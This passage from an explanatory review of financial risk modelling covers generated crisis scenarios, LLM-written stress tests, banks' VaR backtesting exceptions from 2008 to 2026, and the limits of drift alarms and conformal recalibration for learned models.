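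Because few training examples lie in the tail, a generator's tail may be too short at one point in training and too long at another. Zhao and colleagues' own contribution is to pool samples from 20 saved versions of the same model so that these errors partly cancel. Pooling barely helped the Wasserstein GAN, whose versions mostly erred in the same direction.

Tail-GAN's lead over the Wasserstein GAN was large in this test but much smaller in *Risk Management with Feature-Enriched Generative Adversarial Networks (FE-GAN)* (2024), where both models received additional inputs. There, they did about equally well on 5% VaR, and Tail-GAN was only marginally better on ES.

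A close match between simulated and real data sometimes shows only that the generator reproduces the data it learned from. The diffusion model in *Diffusion Generative Models Meet Compressed Sensing, with Applications to Imaging and Finance* (2025) condenses 126 US economic series into six factors. Portfolios built from its output had left-tail percentiles within 0.01 to 0.04 percentage points of those from real data, which a bank could calculate without the model.

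Serruya and Katz (2026), in *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks*, attempted the harder test, using crises that were not in the training data. Their system, GRID, starts from conditions just before a crisis and generates 12 monthly steps for six variables, including the VIX, a long-term interest rate and the spread on high-yield bonds. From the final state, a separate model trained only on pre-crisis data predicts the S&P 500's return over the following 12 months. GRID samples paths in proportion to the predicted loss, while a method that only searched for the worst path would tend to return many versions of the same one.

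Serruya and Katz compared GRID's 50 riskiest paths with what happened after the dot-com crash, in the 2008 crisis and in the pandemic. The average correlations were 0.27, 0.28 and 0.43. They call the scenarios highly correlated with real crises, but even a correlation of 0.43 means that the paths share less than a fifth of their variation with the real crisis. Correlation also ignores the size of the moves, so a path in which spreads and the VIX rise slightly and shares fall slightly can score well. One rival method had a higher correlation than GRID for 2008 (0.38) but a negative one for the other two crises. As Serruya and Katz acknowledge, a plausible crisis need not resemble the one that occurred.

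The predicted losses are weaker evidence. The return predictor was less accurate than a constant forecast of the average return in two of the three crises, and only slightly more accurate in 2008. The reported VaR for 2008 means that one scenario in 20 had a loss above 94%, whereas the S&P 500 fell about 57% from its 2007 peak to its 2009 low. The reported ES is lower than the VaR in all three crises, which is impossible if both describe the same losses. GRID also limits each monthly step according to the largest moves in its training data, so it cannot produce a month with much larger moves than those on record.

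### Does training on generated crises improve forecasts?

Evidence on whether simulated crises help is thin, and comes more from trading and hedging than from forecasts of VaR or ES. *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trained a trading agent on artificial crashes and reports better results, including in the 2025 market fall over US tariffs. But it lists 2025 among the periods whose patterns it used, along with 2007–2009 and 2020–2021, so the tariff test may not have been new to the system. He and colleagues found hedging gains for 9 March 2020, but they used only one price path per company.

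Generating more samples will probably add little on its own, because the generated data contain only the information in the original losses plus whatever the designer assumed. Suppose a bank estimates a tail index of 4 from 25 losses and builds a generator with that tail. A million generated days will put the 1-in-2,500-day loss at 6.7% with almost no sampling error. If the true index is 3, the correct figure is 8.8%, and generating another million days will not fix the error.

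The generator's assumptions can still be useful. For example, a developer can let shares and bonds fall together, although they rarely did so in the training years. This adds the developer's judgement to the training data, so the generator's value depends on how good that judgement is.

### Scenarios written by people

Bank stress tests rely directly on human judgement. Authorities such as the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank write a scenario in which the economy does badly, and banks calculate what they would lose. Banks also replay past crises and write their own scenarios. For a fund with $60 million in shares and $40 million in bonds, a scenario might have share prices fall by 40% and bond prices by 15% over several months. The fund would lose $24 million on its shares and $6 million on its bonds, or $30 million in total. Nobody has to estimate how often this happens, and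 the scenario can include events with no precedent in the data. But the fund doesn't learn how likely the loss is, and the scenario includes only what its writers thought of.

*LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025), since updated with 2026 data, tested whether language models could write stress scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Meta's much older Llama-3.1-8B wrote scenarios for the G7 economies, each with figures for growth, inflation and interest rates. Soleimani kept 2,420 that passed checks for format and consistency.

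The wording of the prompt explained more of the variation in severity than anything else. When Soleimani removed the suggested ranges for severity, the recessions GPT-5.6-luna generated became 1.6 percentage points milder. Adding news to the prompt mattered only when the prompt left the size of the shock open. How severe a story sounded was only weakly related to how severe its numbers were. In 90% of cases, Llama stated a change that did not match the level it gave. Soleimani concludes that these models are best used to write the story and pick out exposed sectors once a person has set the severity.

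The portfolio losses in this study also depend on assumed links between the economy and markets. In one estimate, stressed VaR was 4.06 times its normal level. That multiple rose to 4.31 when the starting interest rate was one percentage point lower and fell to 3.81 when it was one point higher.

### Starting from the loss

In a reverse stress test, a firm starts with a loss that would ruin it and works out what could cause that loss. Suppose the same fund would have to close after losing $20 million. If market moves are normally distributed, the most likely way to lose that amount splits the loss among the holdings in proportion to their component VaR. With the volatilities used earlier (1.2% a day for shares and 0.4% for bonds) and a correlation of −0.2, shares account for 99.5% of the loss, with share prices falling 33% and bonds almost unchanged. If the correlation is +0.5, shares fall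 29% and bonds fall 6%.

The fund therefore needs to run the test under several correlations, but it doesn't need a tail index. For a portfolio with options, where losses are not proportional to price moves, it can generate many scenarios and keep those that lose at least $20 million. GRID similarly favours paths with large predicted losses. A generator trained on prices will still miss causes that aren't in the price data, such as a lender withdrawing its credit line or the failure of the bank that sold the fund its hedge, so people have to add those.

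The test is most useful when a surprisingly small market move would close the fund. Suppose the fund has sold so much insurance against a crash that a 10% fall in share prices in one day would close it. If the market's one-day 99% VaR is 3%, as in the earlier table, a fall of at least 10% happens about once every 50 years with a tail index of 4 and about once every 15 years with a tail index of 3. The fund can buy back some of the insurance without knowing which tail index is right.

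## What happened to risk models when calm periods ended?

In several market shocks since 2007, banks' risk models forecast low risk after a quiet spell and raised their forecasts only once losses had begun. Almost all of those models were conventional. Learned models have mostly been tested on the same shocks in replays, where researchers run a model over past data as if it were live. They did better than conventional models in some replays and worse in others, and at least one learned model set VaR far too high during the March 2020 crash.

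### How a calm year lowers the forecast

The mechanism is easiest to see in historical simulation. With a window of 250 trading days, about a year, the 99% VaR is the third-worst loss in the window. Suppose a $100 million portfolio has had a quiet year in which its three worst daily losses were $2.9 million, $2.6 million and $2.3 million, so its VaR is $2.3 million. Five turbulent days follow. The table gives the VaR for each day, calculated the evening before, from historical simulation and from the GARCH model described earlier. Both start at $2.3 million.

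| Day | Profit or loss | VaR, historical simulation | VaR, GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$5 million | $2.3 million (exception) | $2.3 million (exception) |
| 2 | −$4 million | $2.6 million (exception) | $4.3 million |
| 3 | −$7 million | $2.9 million (exception) | $5.0 million (exception) |
| 4 | +$3 million | $4.0 million | $7.0 million |
| 5 | −$6 million | $4.0 million (exception) | $6.9 million |

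Historical simulation has four exceptions in five days, and GARCH, which reacts faster, has two. Neither model raises its forecast before the first $5 million loss.

After the crash, VaR can overstate risk. The crash days stay in the window for 250 trading days, about a year, and keep VaR high even if markets calm down within a month. They then drop out within the same week, and VaR falls back towards $2.5 million although nothing in the market has changed.

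A low VaR also permits larger positions. A trading desk with a VaR limit of $2.33 million can hold $100 million of shares when daily volatility is 1%, and $167 million if volatility drifts down to 0.6%. If volatility then jumps to 3%, a typical daily move in the larger position is $5 million, compared with $3 million in the original one. Until the VaR estimate catches up, losses exceed it on about a third of days. To get back under the limit, the desk would have to sell four-fifths of its shares in a falling market.

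A learned model trained only on quiet years has no examples of what happens when volatility is high, even though its inputs may show that volatility is rising.

### 2007 and 2008

James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń (2017), in the *Journal of Banking & Finance*, compared large US banks' VaR figures with their trading results. The figures were too high before the crisis, but during it losses exceeded them far too often and in clusters. A simple GARCH model fitted to a bank's own daily profit and loss often did better than the bank's much more elaborate model.

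The banks' caution before the crisis is consistent with the idea that models fitted to calm periods underestimate risk when those periods end. A VaR can be too high for a quiet market and still much too low for the turbulent one that follows.

### March 2020

US banks recorded 207 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, according to the trade publication Risk.net (*US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*). The US market-risk rule covered 32 bank holding companies at the time, so correct models would have produced about 20 exceptions.

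The fullest account is *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), by Federal Reserve staff. It covers nine systemically important banks, which had 57 exceptions between them, an average of 6.3 each. A correct model would average 0.6 in a quarter. The banks lost about $6.3 billion on the days of those exceptions. Credit trading contributed to 50 of the 57 exceptions, interest-rate trading to 32 and share trading to 20.

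The staff ran simple benchmark models over the same quarter to find out whether the banks' models were at fault. The table shows how many exceptions each would have had on three indices and on an equal mix of them.

| Benchmark model | S&P 500 | US Treasury bonds | Corporate bonds | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, re-estimated daily | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters from 2019 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
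| GARCH, parameters from 2019, data a week late | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Historical simulation | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week late | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The banks averaged 6.3 exceptions, close to the best benchmark's six, on portfolios that were far more complicated. Under most of the models, the mixed portfolio had more exceptions than any of its parts. This is probably because its VaR relies on bonds gaining when shares fall, and on several days in mid-March both fell together.

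GARCH had three more exceptions when it kept its 2019 parameters. Its α, which sets how strongly the latest shock moves the forecast, was 0.29 when estimated on the year to 6 March and 0.39 on the year to 28 March. After a 5% fall, the higher α makes VaR roughly 15% larger. Under the old parameters, about a quarter of a shock's effect on the variance would remain after ten trading days, compared with 96% under the new ones. Each estimate uses only 261 days of data, and its margin of error is wide enough that the change in α alone could be due to chance. The three extra exceptions are firmer evidence that the old parameters did harm.

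The S&P 500 fell 12% on its worst day of 2020, compared with about 9% on its worst day of 2008 and 6% on a one-in-100 day in 2007–2009. The VIX's largest one-day rise in 2020 was 24.9 points, compared with 7.0 points on a one-in-100 day in 2007–2009. Comparing the worst day of 2020 with a one-in-100 day of the earlier crisis exaggerates how unusual the 2020 shock was.

The Federal Reserve's stress scenario, published a month before the crash, also underestimated some market moves. The extra yield on five-year municipal bonds rose by 2.15 percentage points, compared with 0.28 in the scenario, and the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 1.3 points, compared with 0.6. For investment-grade credit derivatives, though, the scenario was much harsher than what happened.

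Despite the exceptions, the largest banks made money from trading in March 2020. Trading volumes surged, and profits on trades made during the day, which the backtest leaves out, more than covered the losses on positions held from the evening before. In 2008, volumes dried up and the banks lost heavily.

### What supervisors did about it

Six exceptions raise a US bank's capital multiplier from 3.00 to 3.50. The multiplier applies both to the current VaR and to a VaR calibrated to a past period of stress, so required capital would have risen by a sixth, on top of the increase from higher VaR, just after the banks had taken losses. Regulators feared that banks would respond by lending less and trading less with customers.

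Regulators first let banks keep, until 30 September 2020, the multiplier that had applied at the end of 2019. This reduced the market-risk capital the banks needed by about $3.3 billion, or 9%. Regulators then studied the exceptions and excluded all of those between 6 and 27 March from the count. They still counted exceptions outside those dates, which they traced mostly to month-end valuation adjustments or to risks specific to one bank.

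The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let firms offset the increase in capital requirements from new exceptions by holding less capital against risks that VaR leaves out. Its stated aim was to avoid procyclical requirements, which tighten just as conditions worsen.

### From 2021 to 2026

The later record comes from banks' quarterly disclosures, as counted in two Risk.net articles, *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* and *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*.

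| Period | Exceptions per quarter at US banks |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2020 | 207 |
| Second quarter of 2020 to third quarter of 2021 | 7 at most |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 to first quarter of 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 34 |

The sample had 34 banks at the end of 2024. If all their models were exactly right, together they would average about 21 exceptions a quarter. The quarterly counts of seven or fewer in the year and a half after the crash therefore mean that the models overstated risk, as they would if March 2020 was still in their windows. The 34 exceptions in spring 2025 were about 1.6 times the expected number, a much milder failure than in 2020, when the ratio was about ten.

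Counting the days when losses exceed VaR ignores the size of those losses. Goldman Sachs lost a total of $687 million on two days during the market turmoil of August 2024, according to Global Trading's *Goldman lost $687m on two days during August turmoil*. The average loss of about $340 million a day was more than twice the bank's average one-day VaR of $158 million for the quarter. If returns were normally distributed, losses beyond a 99% VaR would on average be only about 15% larger than the VaR.

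The exceptions of spring 2025 came mostly from the tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April. Goldman Sachs had two in the quarter, with combined losses of $295 million, and JP Morgan had two, with combined losses of $188 million, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. The big US banks also had record trading revenue that quarter. JP Morgan had already had exceptions in earlier quarters, and its multiplier rose to 3.5. In Europe, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two exceptions each in April, according to Risk.net's *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*. Deutsche Bank's total for the past 250 days reached four, one short of the amber zone.

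In the first quarter of 2026, as the crisis in the Middle East unsettled energy markets, Goldman Sachs had three VAR exceptions, and JP Morgan and Bank of America had two each. Goldman's multiplier rose above 3 for the first time in more than a decade (Walker, 2026, *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*). The multiplier exceeds 3 only when a bank has at least five exceptions in 250 days, so Goldman must already have had at least two from earlier in that period.

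Clearing houses guarantee futures trades and collect deposits called margin from both sides. Their newer VaR-based models soften sudden jumps in margin, but the banks that clear trades through the clearing houses complain that the models are harder to predict and tend to set margins too low (Clancy (2026), in *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models*).

By late August 2026, equity VaR at the top US banks had reached its highest level since 2020 (Buttle, 2026, *Equity VAR at top US banks hits highest level since 2020*). US banks' exceptions still more than doubled in the third quarter, and Bank of America and Goldman Sachs received higher capital multipliers (Buttle, 2026, *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*).

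Most of the models behind these counts were probably conventional, since historical simulation and its relatives have long dominated the models that supervisors approve. The exceptions therefore say little about learned models directly. (Lenders' default models, some of them learned, went wrong in the pandemic for a different reason: government support broke the link between unemployment and default.)

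### Replays of learned models

The most favourable result for a learned model tested on data from March 2020 comes from *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from a family of conventional volatility models in which the assumed distribution of shocks also determines how far a large return moves the next forecast. It replaces that distribution with one learned by a neural network with 97 parameters.

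The assumed distribution of shocks strongly affects the volatility forecast on a crash day. Suppose the FTSE index moves by six standard deviations, starting from normal conditions. With the paper's estimates, the version that assumes normally distributed shocks multiplies its volatility forecast by about 3.3. The version that uses the Student-t distribution, which allows for more extreme shocks, multiplies it by only about 1.5, because it treats a huge move partly as an outlier and caps its response. The network's response has no cap but grows more slowly than that of the version with normally distributed shocks.

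Zhao and his co-authors re-estimated every model each day for eight share indices. The table shows each model's average penalty across the indices, where lower is better. The penalty scores VaR and ES jointly at the 2.5% level and is closely related to FZ0.

| Model | January to June 2020 | January 2020 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distribution, short training | 3.15 | 2.18 |
| Normal distribution | 3.43 | 2.22 |
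| Student-t distribution | 3.43 | 2.21 |

The learned version had the lowest penalty on all eight indices in the first half of 2020. If returns were normal, its lead of 0.28 would about equal the gain from correcting a volatility forecast that is 25% too low. Over the whole period, its lead was 0.04 or less, and about half of its lead over the normal version came from those six months, which make up 8% of the days.

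The eight indices crashed in the same weeks, so they amount to little more than one event. On seven of them, a statistical test could not distinguish the normal version from the best model. Of the four versions of the network tested, the one with the best results on tail losses fit the whole distribution of returns worst. Longer training improved the overall fit but raised the tail penalty in the crisis.

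A learned model can also fail by overreacting. *Estimating value at risk* (2022) compares an LSTM with GARCH on share portfolios over 500 days from 6 March 2020. The LSTM's training data contained no comparable extremes, and its VaR rose very sharply in the crash. GARCH's VaR rose slightly later and required much less capital. The backtest would not penalize an excessive VaR, because it causes no exceptions, but a bank that followed it would have had to sell or raise capital during the crash. The LSTM still had the best average quantile loss, closely followed by a version of GARCH. Plain historical simulation most often had an exception rate near its target, but this is easier to achieve over a long period than in a crash, because too few exceptions afterwards can offset too many during the crash.

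*Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (Herrig, 2025), a master's thesis, tested networks that output a mixture of normal distributions instead of a single value at risk (VaR). They did poorly on three share indices in the calm years 2017 and 2018, but better overall than historical simulation and GARCH in the turbulent years 2021 and 2022. By then, March 2020 was probably in their training data, so the result is evidence about a second shock, not a first one. Results also varied with the starting point of training. The thesis follows up *Neural Networks and Value at Risk* (2020), which found fewer VaR breaches with a similar network, but in simulated markets, and left a test on the pandemic to later work.

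Other replays found no advantage for learned models. *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (Gross and Kruger, 2025) used S&P 500 data from 1991 to 2020, which cover both crises. Its learned models, networks of probabilistic links between variables, forecast ten-day VaR about as well as historical simulation, even though the networks also used forecasts of future returns. Conventional autoregressive models did best. In the Federal Reserve comparison described earlier, Kilic's LSTM had a much larger volatility error than the plain HAR formula in early 2020. Brini split the sample at 1 March 2020 and found that nearly all the foundation models that were less accurate than Log-HAR before that date were also less accurate after it. The gaps between models widened, so the choice of model mattered more in the later period.

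Zhao and colleagues' test period includes the tariff shock of April 2025, but they don't report separate results for it. So far, most of the evidence on how learned market-risk models perform in a crisis comes from one spring.

Averages can also hide the failures that matter most to a bank. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) treats a model's gain over a benchmark in each period like an investment return, and divides the average gain by the typical size of the bad periods. The study covers US economic data, not market losses. Neural networks cut the average squared error for next-quarter growth by more than professional forecasters did, but the professionals had far fewer bad failures. On inflation, most learned models lost their advantage after 2021, although one neural network kept it. A similar measure for VaR and ES forecasts would show whether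 a model's gains in good years outweigh its worst month.

### Bad models or extraordinary markets?

Abboud and colleagues concluded that unusual markets, rather than deficient models, mainly caused the exceptions in March 2020. Their benchmarks did no better than the banks' models, and many risk factors moved further than in 2008. After April 2025, bankers likewise told Global Trading that exceptions were unavoidable when tariffs were driving volatility.

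The benchmark comparison shows that banks did about as well as good standard models, but those models also learn from a recent window, so they share the banks' weakness when calm periods end. Understating VaR costs a bank more than overstating it, so banks, unlike a GARCH benchmark, tend to set it high. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept banks' exceptions down.

Some of the exceptions were avoidable even in that market. On the mixed portfolio, historical simulation had nine exceptions when a correct model would have had fewer than one. An up-to-date GARCH model would have avoided three of them, but GARCH did nearly twice as badly with late data and old parameters. Abboud and colleagues cite work by Anderson and Mawhirter showing that trading desks' models were slow to reflect new information during the crash.

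Comparing banks also helps tell the two explanations apart. An extraordinary market should cause exceptions at most banks at once, as in March 2020, while a faulty model should keep causing them at the same bank, even in quarters when its rivals have none. In the second quarter of 2022, 14 banks accounted for all 30 exceptions, and *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* names Huntington Bancshares and HSBC North America as repeat cases. This suggests that both causes were at work, though it isn't conclusive, since a bank can also have repeated exceptions because it holds unusual positions.

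Part of the disagreement is about what VaR is for. If it is a forecast of tomorrow's risk from the information available at the time, it should be judged against the best available model, and most banks did reasonably well in 2020. If it sets the capital a bank needs to survive a crash, an average of 6.3 exceptions in a quarter is a failure whatever the cause. The newer Basel formula partly separates these purposes by basing capital on ES in a past period of stress, so the recent window matters less.

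In 2020, regulators attributed every bank's exceptions in those three weeks to the market, so the relief helped banks whose data arrived a week late as well as banks with sound models.

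## Can a model notice that conditions have changed and correct itself?

A risk model can correct itself after its errors show up in losses, but it can rarely detect a change in conditions beforehand. If the link between inputs and losses changes while the inputs look normal, the model cannot detect the change from those inputs. Automatic recalibration has brought exception rates close to their target on average, but it has also raised VaR and worked less well on the most volatile days.

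### Refitting on newer data

The simplest remedy is to refit the model by estimating its parameters again on the latest data. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) compares conventional models fitted to one to eight years of data and refitted at intervals from a week to a year. Quarterly refits on at least four years of data were enough, and more frequent refits helped mainly when the data window was short.

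Refitting can also move a model further from its target. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) tests a conventional model in which the market switches between 18 hidden states. Losses should have exceeded the model's 95% VaR on about 29 of the 572 test days. They exceeded it on 26 days with fixed parameters and on 19 with quarterly refits. The difference could be due to chance, but refitting showed no sign of helping.

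How fast a refitted model adapts depends on how much old data it keeps. Suppose the daily volatility of a $100 million portfolio doubles from 1% to 2%, so that the correct 99% VaR rises from $2.33 million to $4.65 million. Fifty trading days later, historical simulation gives about $3.3 million with a 250-day window and $2.8 million with a 500-day window, even if the bank recalculates it every evening. The shorter window adapts faster but gives noisier estimates. If returns are normally distributed, the standard error of the 99% VaR estimate is about 10% of the VaR with 250 days of data and 7% with 500.

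Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, use the data to choose the window each day. Their method compares forecasts from a long window with those from shorter ones, using only the most recent days. It rejects the long window if its penalty exceeds a shorter window's by more than chance would explain, and uses the longest window it has not rejected. The table gives the average joint penalty for VaR and ES on the S&P 500 (lower is better). All these forecasts come directly from past returns, as in historical simulation, so the results are evidence about conventional models.

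| Window | 2006–2025 | 2008 crisis | Pandemic | 2025 tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 days | 2.36 | 3.66 | 4.18 | 2.39 |
| 500 days | 2.41 | 3.83 | 4.11 | 2.40 |
| 750 days | 2.42 | 4.04 | 4.22 | 2.30 |
| All past data | 2.44 | 4.18 | 4.14 | 2.33 |
| Chosen each day | 2.26 | 3.25 | 4.05 | 2.31 |

The adaptive window helped most in 2008, when the crisis lasted long enough for a short window to fill with crisis data. The pandemic crash was over in weeks, and the adaptive window's gain over a fixed 250-day window was only 3%. The 750-day window did best in the tariff episode. An earlier adaptive method outperformed this one in 2008 and the pandemic, but its forecasts spiked more sharply after extreme losses, which Li and colleagues interpret as overreaction.

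A learned model cannot shorten its training window as much as a conventional model can, because it has more parameters to estimate. In the study of US stocks described earlier, a plain neural network trained on 1% of the data did worse than a conventional model.

### Alarms on the inputs

A drift alarm compares a model's recent inputs with its training data and alerts staff when the two differ too much. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bands, multiplies the change in each band's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, and adds up the results. Suppose 50% of applicants had low debts, 30% medium and 20% high when the lender trained its model. The PSI is 0.06 if the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%, and 0.24 if they are 30%, 30% and 40%. The conventional threshold for a significant change is 0.1.

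The PSI measures how far the inputs have moved, which can differ greatly from how much the move worsens the model's predictions. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, shows this with data from supply chains, not finance. Lee trained boosted trees on records from before February 2020 for eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms. For each order, the system gave a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. On orders after July 2020, the share of sets that included the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another.

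Three standard drift tests, including the PSI, flagged all eight tasks. The PSI did so partly because its threshold was 0.002, far below the usual 0.1. The amount of drift was also barely correlated with the damage (rank correlation of at most 0.19).

Dependence on a single input was a better warning. Lee found that the top input's share of a model's total Shapley importance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the damage. At least two of the worst failures came from models that relied on an order's document number, which hardly ever recurs in later data, so a careful developer might have avoided them. The measure worked much less well for random forests and neural networks. Still, a bank can calculate it before using a model. If unemployment accounted for half of a default model's total importance, the model would deserve extra scrutiny, because the link between unemployment and defaults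 broke in 2020.

### What a model cannot learn from its own inputs

Input alarms cannot detect a change that affects only the link between inputs and losses, such as when a lender's applicants look the same as before but default more often. Any alarm calculated from their applications is exactly as likely to go off as it was before the change. The model's own confidence doesn't help either, because the model calculates it from the same applications.

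Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, puts a number on this limit. Take the share of changed periods in which an alarm goes off and the share of unchanged periods in which it stays silent, and average the two. A coin toss scores 50%. No alarm based only on inputs, or on a confidence score calculated from them, can score more than:

½ · (1 + δ)

Here δ measures how far the distribution of the inputs has moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. If δ is 0.2, the best possible alarm scores 60%. If δ is 0, every alarm scores 50%, no matter how sophisticated it is or how many borrowers or shares it covers. Sanderink acknowledges that researchers who study data streams already knew the basic result.

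A lender can sometimes get around the limit by monitoring something else that moves with the change, such as interest rates, so that an alarm can react. But the lender has to know in advance what to monitor, and a change in interest rates alone doesn't show how many more borrowers will default.

Sanderink also tested the idea on boosted trees that rank up to 100 AI-related US shares by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. A companion model predicts how wrong each share's ranking will be, and it had some success with individual shares (a rank correlation of 0.19 with the actual errors). But the average of its predictions over all the shares barely helped identify the days on which the whole ranking was failing, with an AUC of about 0.55 over 1,865 trading days, where 0.5 is random guessing. In the first five months of 2024 the AUC rose to 0.75, probably because the inputs changed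 as well, but a firm can't count on that.

The same averaging worked well on batches of 10,000 images when the images were distorted, with an AUC of 0.955. When only the correct labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.5.

The mathematical limit applies to any model, but the market results come only from simulations on one group of shares between 2016 and February 2025. Sanderink chose the list of AI-related companies with hindsight. The model also predicts which shares will do better than others, not how much a portfolio could lose.

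### Alarms on outcomes

A bank can detect a change in the relationship between inputs and losses by monitoring the losses, but this takes time. If a bank raises an alarm whenever losses exceed its 99% VaR twice within ten trading days, a correct model with independent exceptions triggers a false alarm about once every five years. If volatility doubles and the VaR stays the same, losses exceed it on about 12% of days, and the alarm takes about 20 trading days on average. If losses exceed the VaR on only 2% of days, twice the intended rate, the alarm takes about 350 trading days on average.

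This is because "the number of exceedances is the sample size", as the subtitle of *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) puts it. A year of data on a 99% VaR therefore gives a sample of only two or three. Counting exceedances of a 95% VaR as well gives five times as many, but a model can be right at 95% and wrong further into the tail.

An alarm also has to wait for outcomes. Sanderink's model forecasts 20 days ahead, so an alarm that uses the full results is at least 20 days late. Sanderink shortened the wait by scoring each ranking after five days and raising the alarm once the accumulated shortfalls passed a limit. This early alarm had an AUC of 0.80 for detecting spells in which the ranking failed, compared with 0.71 for the slower version. The 0.55 for averaged uncertainty is for detecting single bad days, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures. The data used to set the limits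 contained 21 breakdowns that the inputs gave no sign of. The early alarm caught ten of them and the slower one caught five. When both caught a breakdown, the early alarm typically did so 25 trading days sooner.

Lenders may wait a year to see a default, but they can watch for borrowers who are 30 days late, as long as being 30 days late still leads to default as often as it used to.

### Recalibrating automatically

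Conformal calibration corrects a forecast without changing the model that produced it. Each day, the bank records the loss minus the VaR forecast. It then adds a buffer to the next day's forecast, large enough that losses would have exceeded the forecast plus the buffer on only the target share of past days. For example, a model might forecast a VaR of $2 million for tomorrow after losses exceeded its forecasts on 20 of the past 500 days. A 1% target allows five exceptions, so the buffer is the sixth-largest recorded difference. If that is $1.5 million, tomorrow's VaR is $3.5 million.

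The method works with any model, but its standard guarantee assumes that past and future errors are interchangeable, which fails when markets change. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) deals with this by adjusting the exception rate it aims for after every outcome:

new level = old level + g · (target − error)

The error is 1 on a day with an exception and 0 otherwise, and g sets how strongly the method reacts. With a target of 1% and g = 0.005, one exception cuts the working level from 1% to about 0.5%, so the next day's buffer reflects rarer and larger shortfalls. Each quiet day raises the level by only 0.005 percentage points, so it takes 99 quiet days to undo the cut. A second exception the next day would cut the level to 0.01%, which requires a buffer larger than any of the past 500 shortfalls. A third would push the level below zero, which no finite VaR can satisfy, so a bank needs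 a cap on the buffer.

The rule balances out at one exception per 100 days, whatever the model or the market does. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) states that after T days, the average exception rate differs from the target by at most (1 + 2g) / (g · T). This guarantee is weak for a 1% VaR. With g = 0.005, it takes about 20,000 trading days, or 80 years, to guarantee an exception rate within one percentage point of the target. Raising g to 0.05 shortens this to about nine years, but a single exception then pushes the level below zero. Actual results are usually much better than this worst case.

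A method can also be correct on average and still err in both directions for long stretches, as Oancea points out. Oancea tested several calibration methods on 48 economic and financial series, aiming for intervals that contain the outcome 90% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals fell below 90% on 20 of the series, and on the worst one its intervals contained the outcome only 75% of the time. Oancea's own method gave wider intervals, which contained the outcome 81% of the time on its worst series.

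### What calibration did for VaR on US shares

Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, tested calibration on a broad US share index over the 1,751 trading days from January 2018 to December 2024, which include the pandemic crash. The three underlying models were historical simulation based on the last 500 days, GARCH with a shock distribution that allows for fat tails, and boosted trees. Schmitt refitted GARCH and the boosted trees every 21 trading days, and chose the settings of most calibration methods on data from before the test period.

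The table shows the share of days on which losses exceeded the 99% VaR, followed by the average VaR on a $100 million portfolio. ACI, DtACI and PID all adjust in response to exceptions. DtACI combines eight versions of ACI with different values of g, and PID adjusts the buffer directly after each outcome. The other methods take a percentile of past shortfalls. One weights them equally, another gives recent ones more weight, and Schmitt's regime-weighted version also gives more weight to days with similar volatility.

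| Calibration | Historical simulation | GARCH | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83%, $3.41m | 1.94%, $2.60m | 4.05%, $1.98m |
| ACI | 1.48%, $4.57m | 1.14%, $3.30m | 1.14%, $3.79m |
| DtACI | 1.88%, $3.25m | 1.54%, $2.99m | 1.66%, $2.99m |
| PID | 1.48%, $3.65m | 1.09%, $3.42m | 1.26%, $3.08m |
| Equal weights | 1.71%, $4.30m | 0.97%, $3.29m | 0.91%, $3.72m |
| Recent days weighted | 0.86%, $4.93m | 0.86%, $3.25m | 0.91%, $3.75m |
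| Regime-weighted | 0.63%, $5.21m | 0.63%, $3.81m | 0.80%, $3.13m |

Without calibration, the learned model was by far the worst, with about 71 exceptions when a correct model would have had 17 or 18. Calibration brought the exception rates of most combinations near 1%, but ACI nearly doubled the trees' average VaR in doing so. Much of that increase corrected a VaR that was far too low. At similar exception rates, the calibrated trees had no consistent advantage over GARCH. Under ACI, both had exceptions on 1.14% of days, but GARCH had a lower VaR. With regime weighting, the trees had a lower VaR but slightly more exceptions.

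The results look worse when the days are split into five groups by recent volatility. With historical simulation, which adapts slowly, ACI had exceptions on 2.29% of the most volatile days, DtACI on 2.00% and PID on 1.71%. All three raise the VaR only after exceptions have occurred, so a few more occur each time the market moves from calm to stress. Regime weighting uses current volatility instead, and it had exceptions on 0.86% of the most volatile days. Each group has only about 350 days, so the difference between ACI and regime weighting is eight exceptions against three. Schmitt found the same pattern on average across 16 other US share portfolios, though they went through the same crises as the index.

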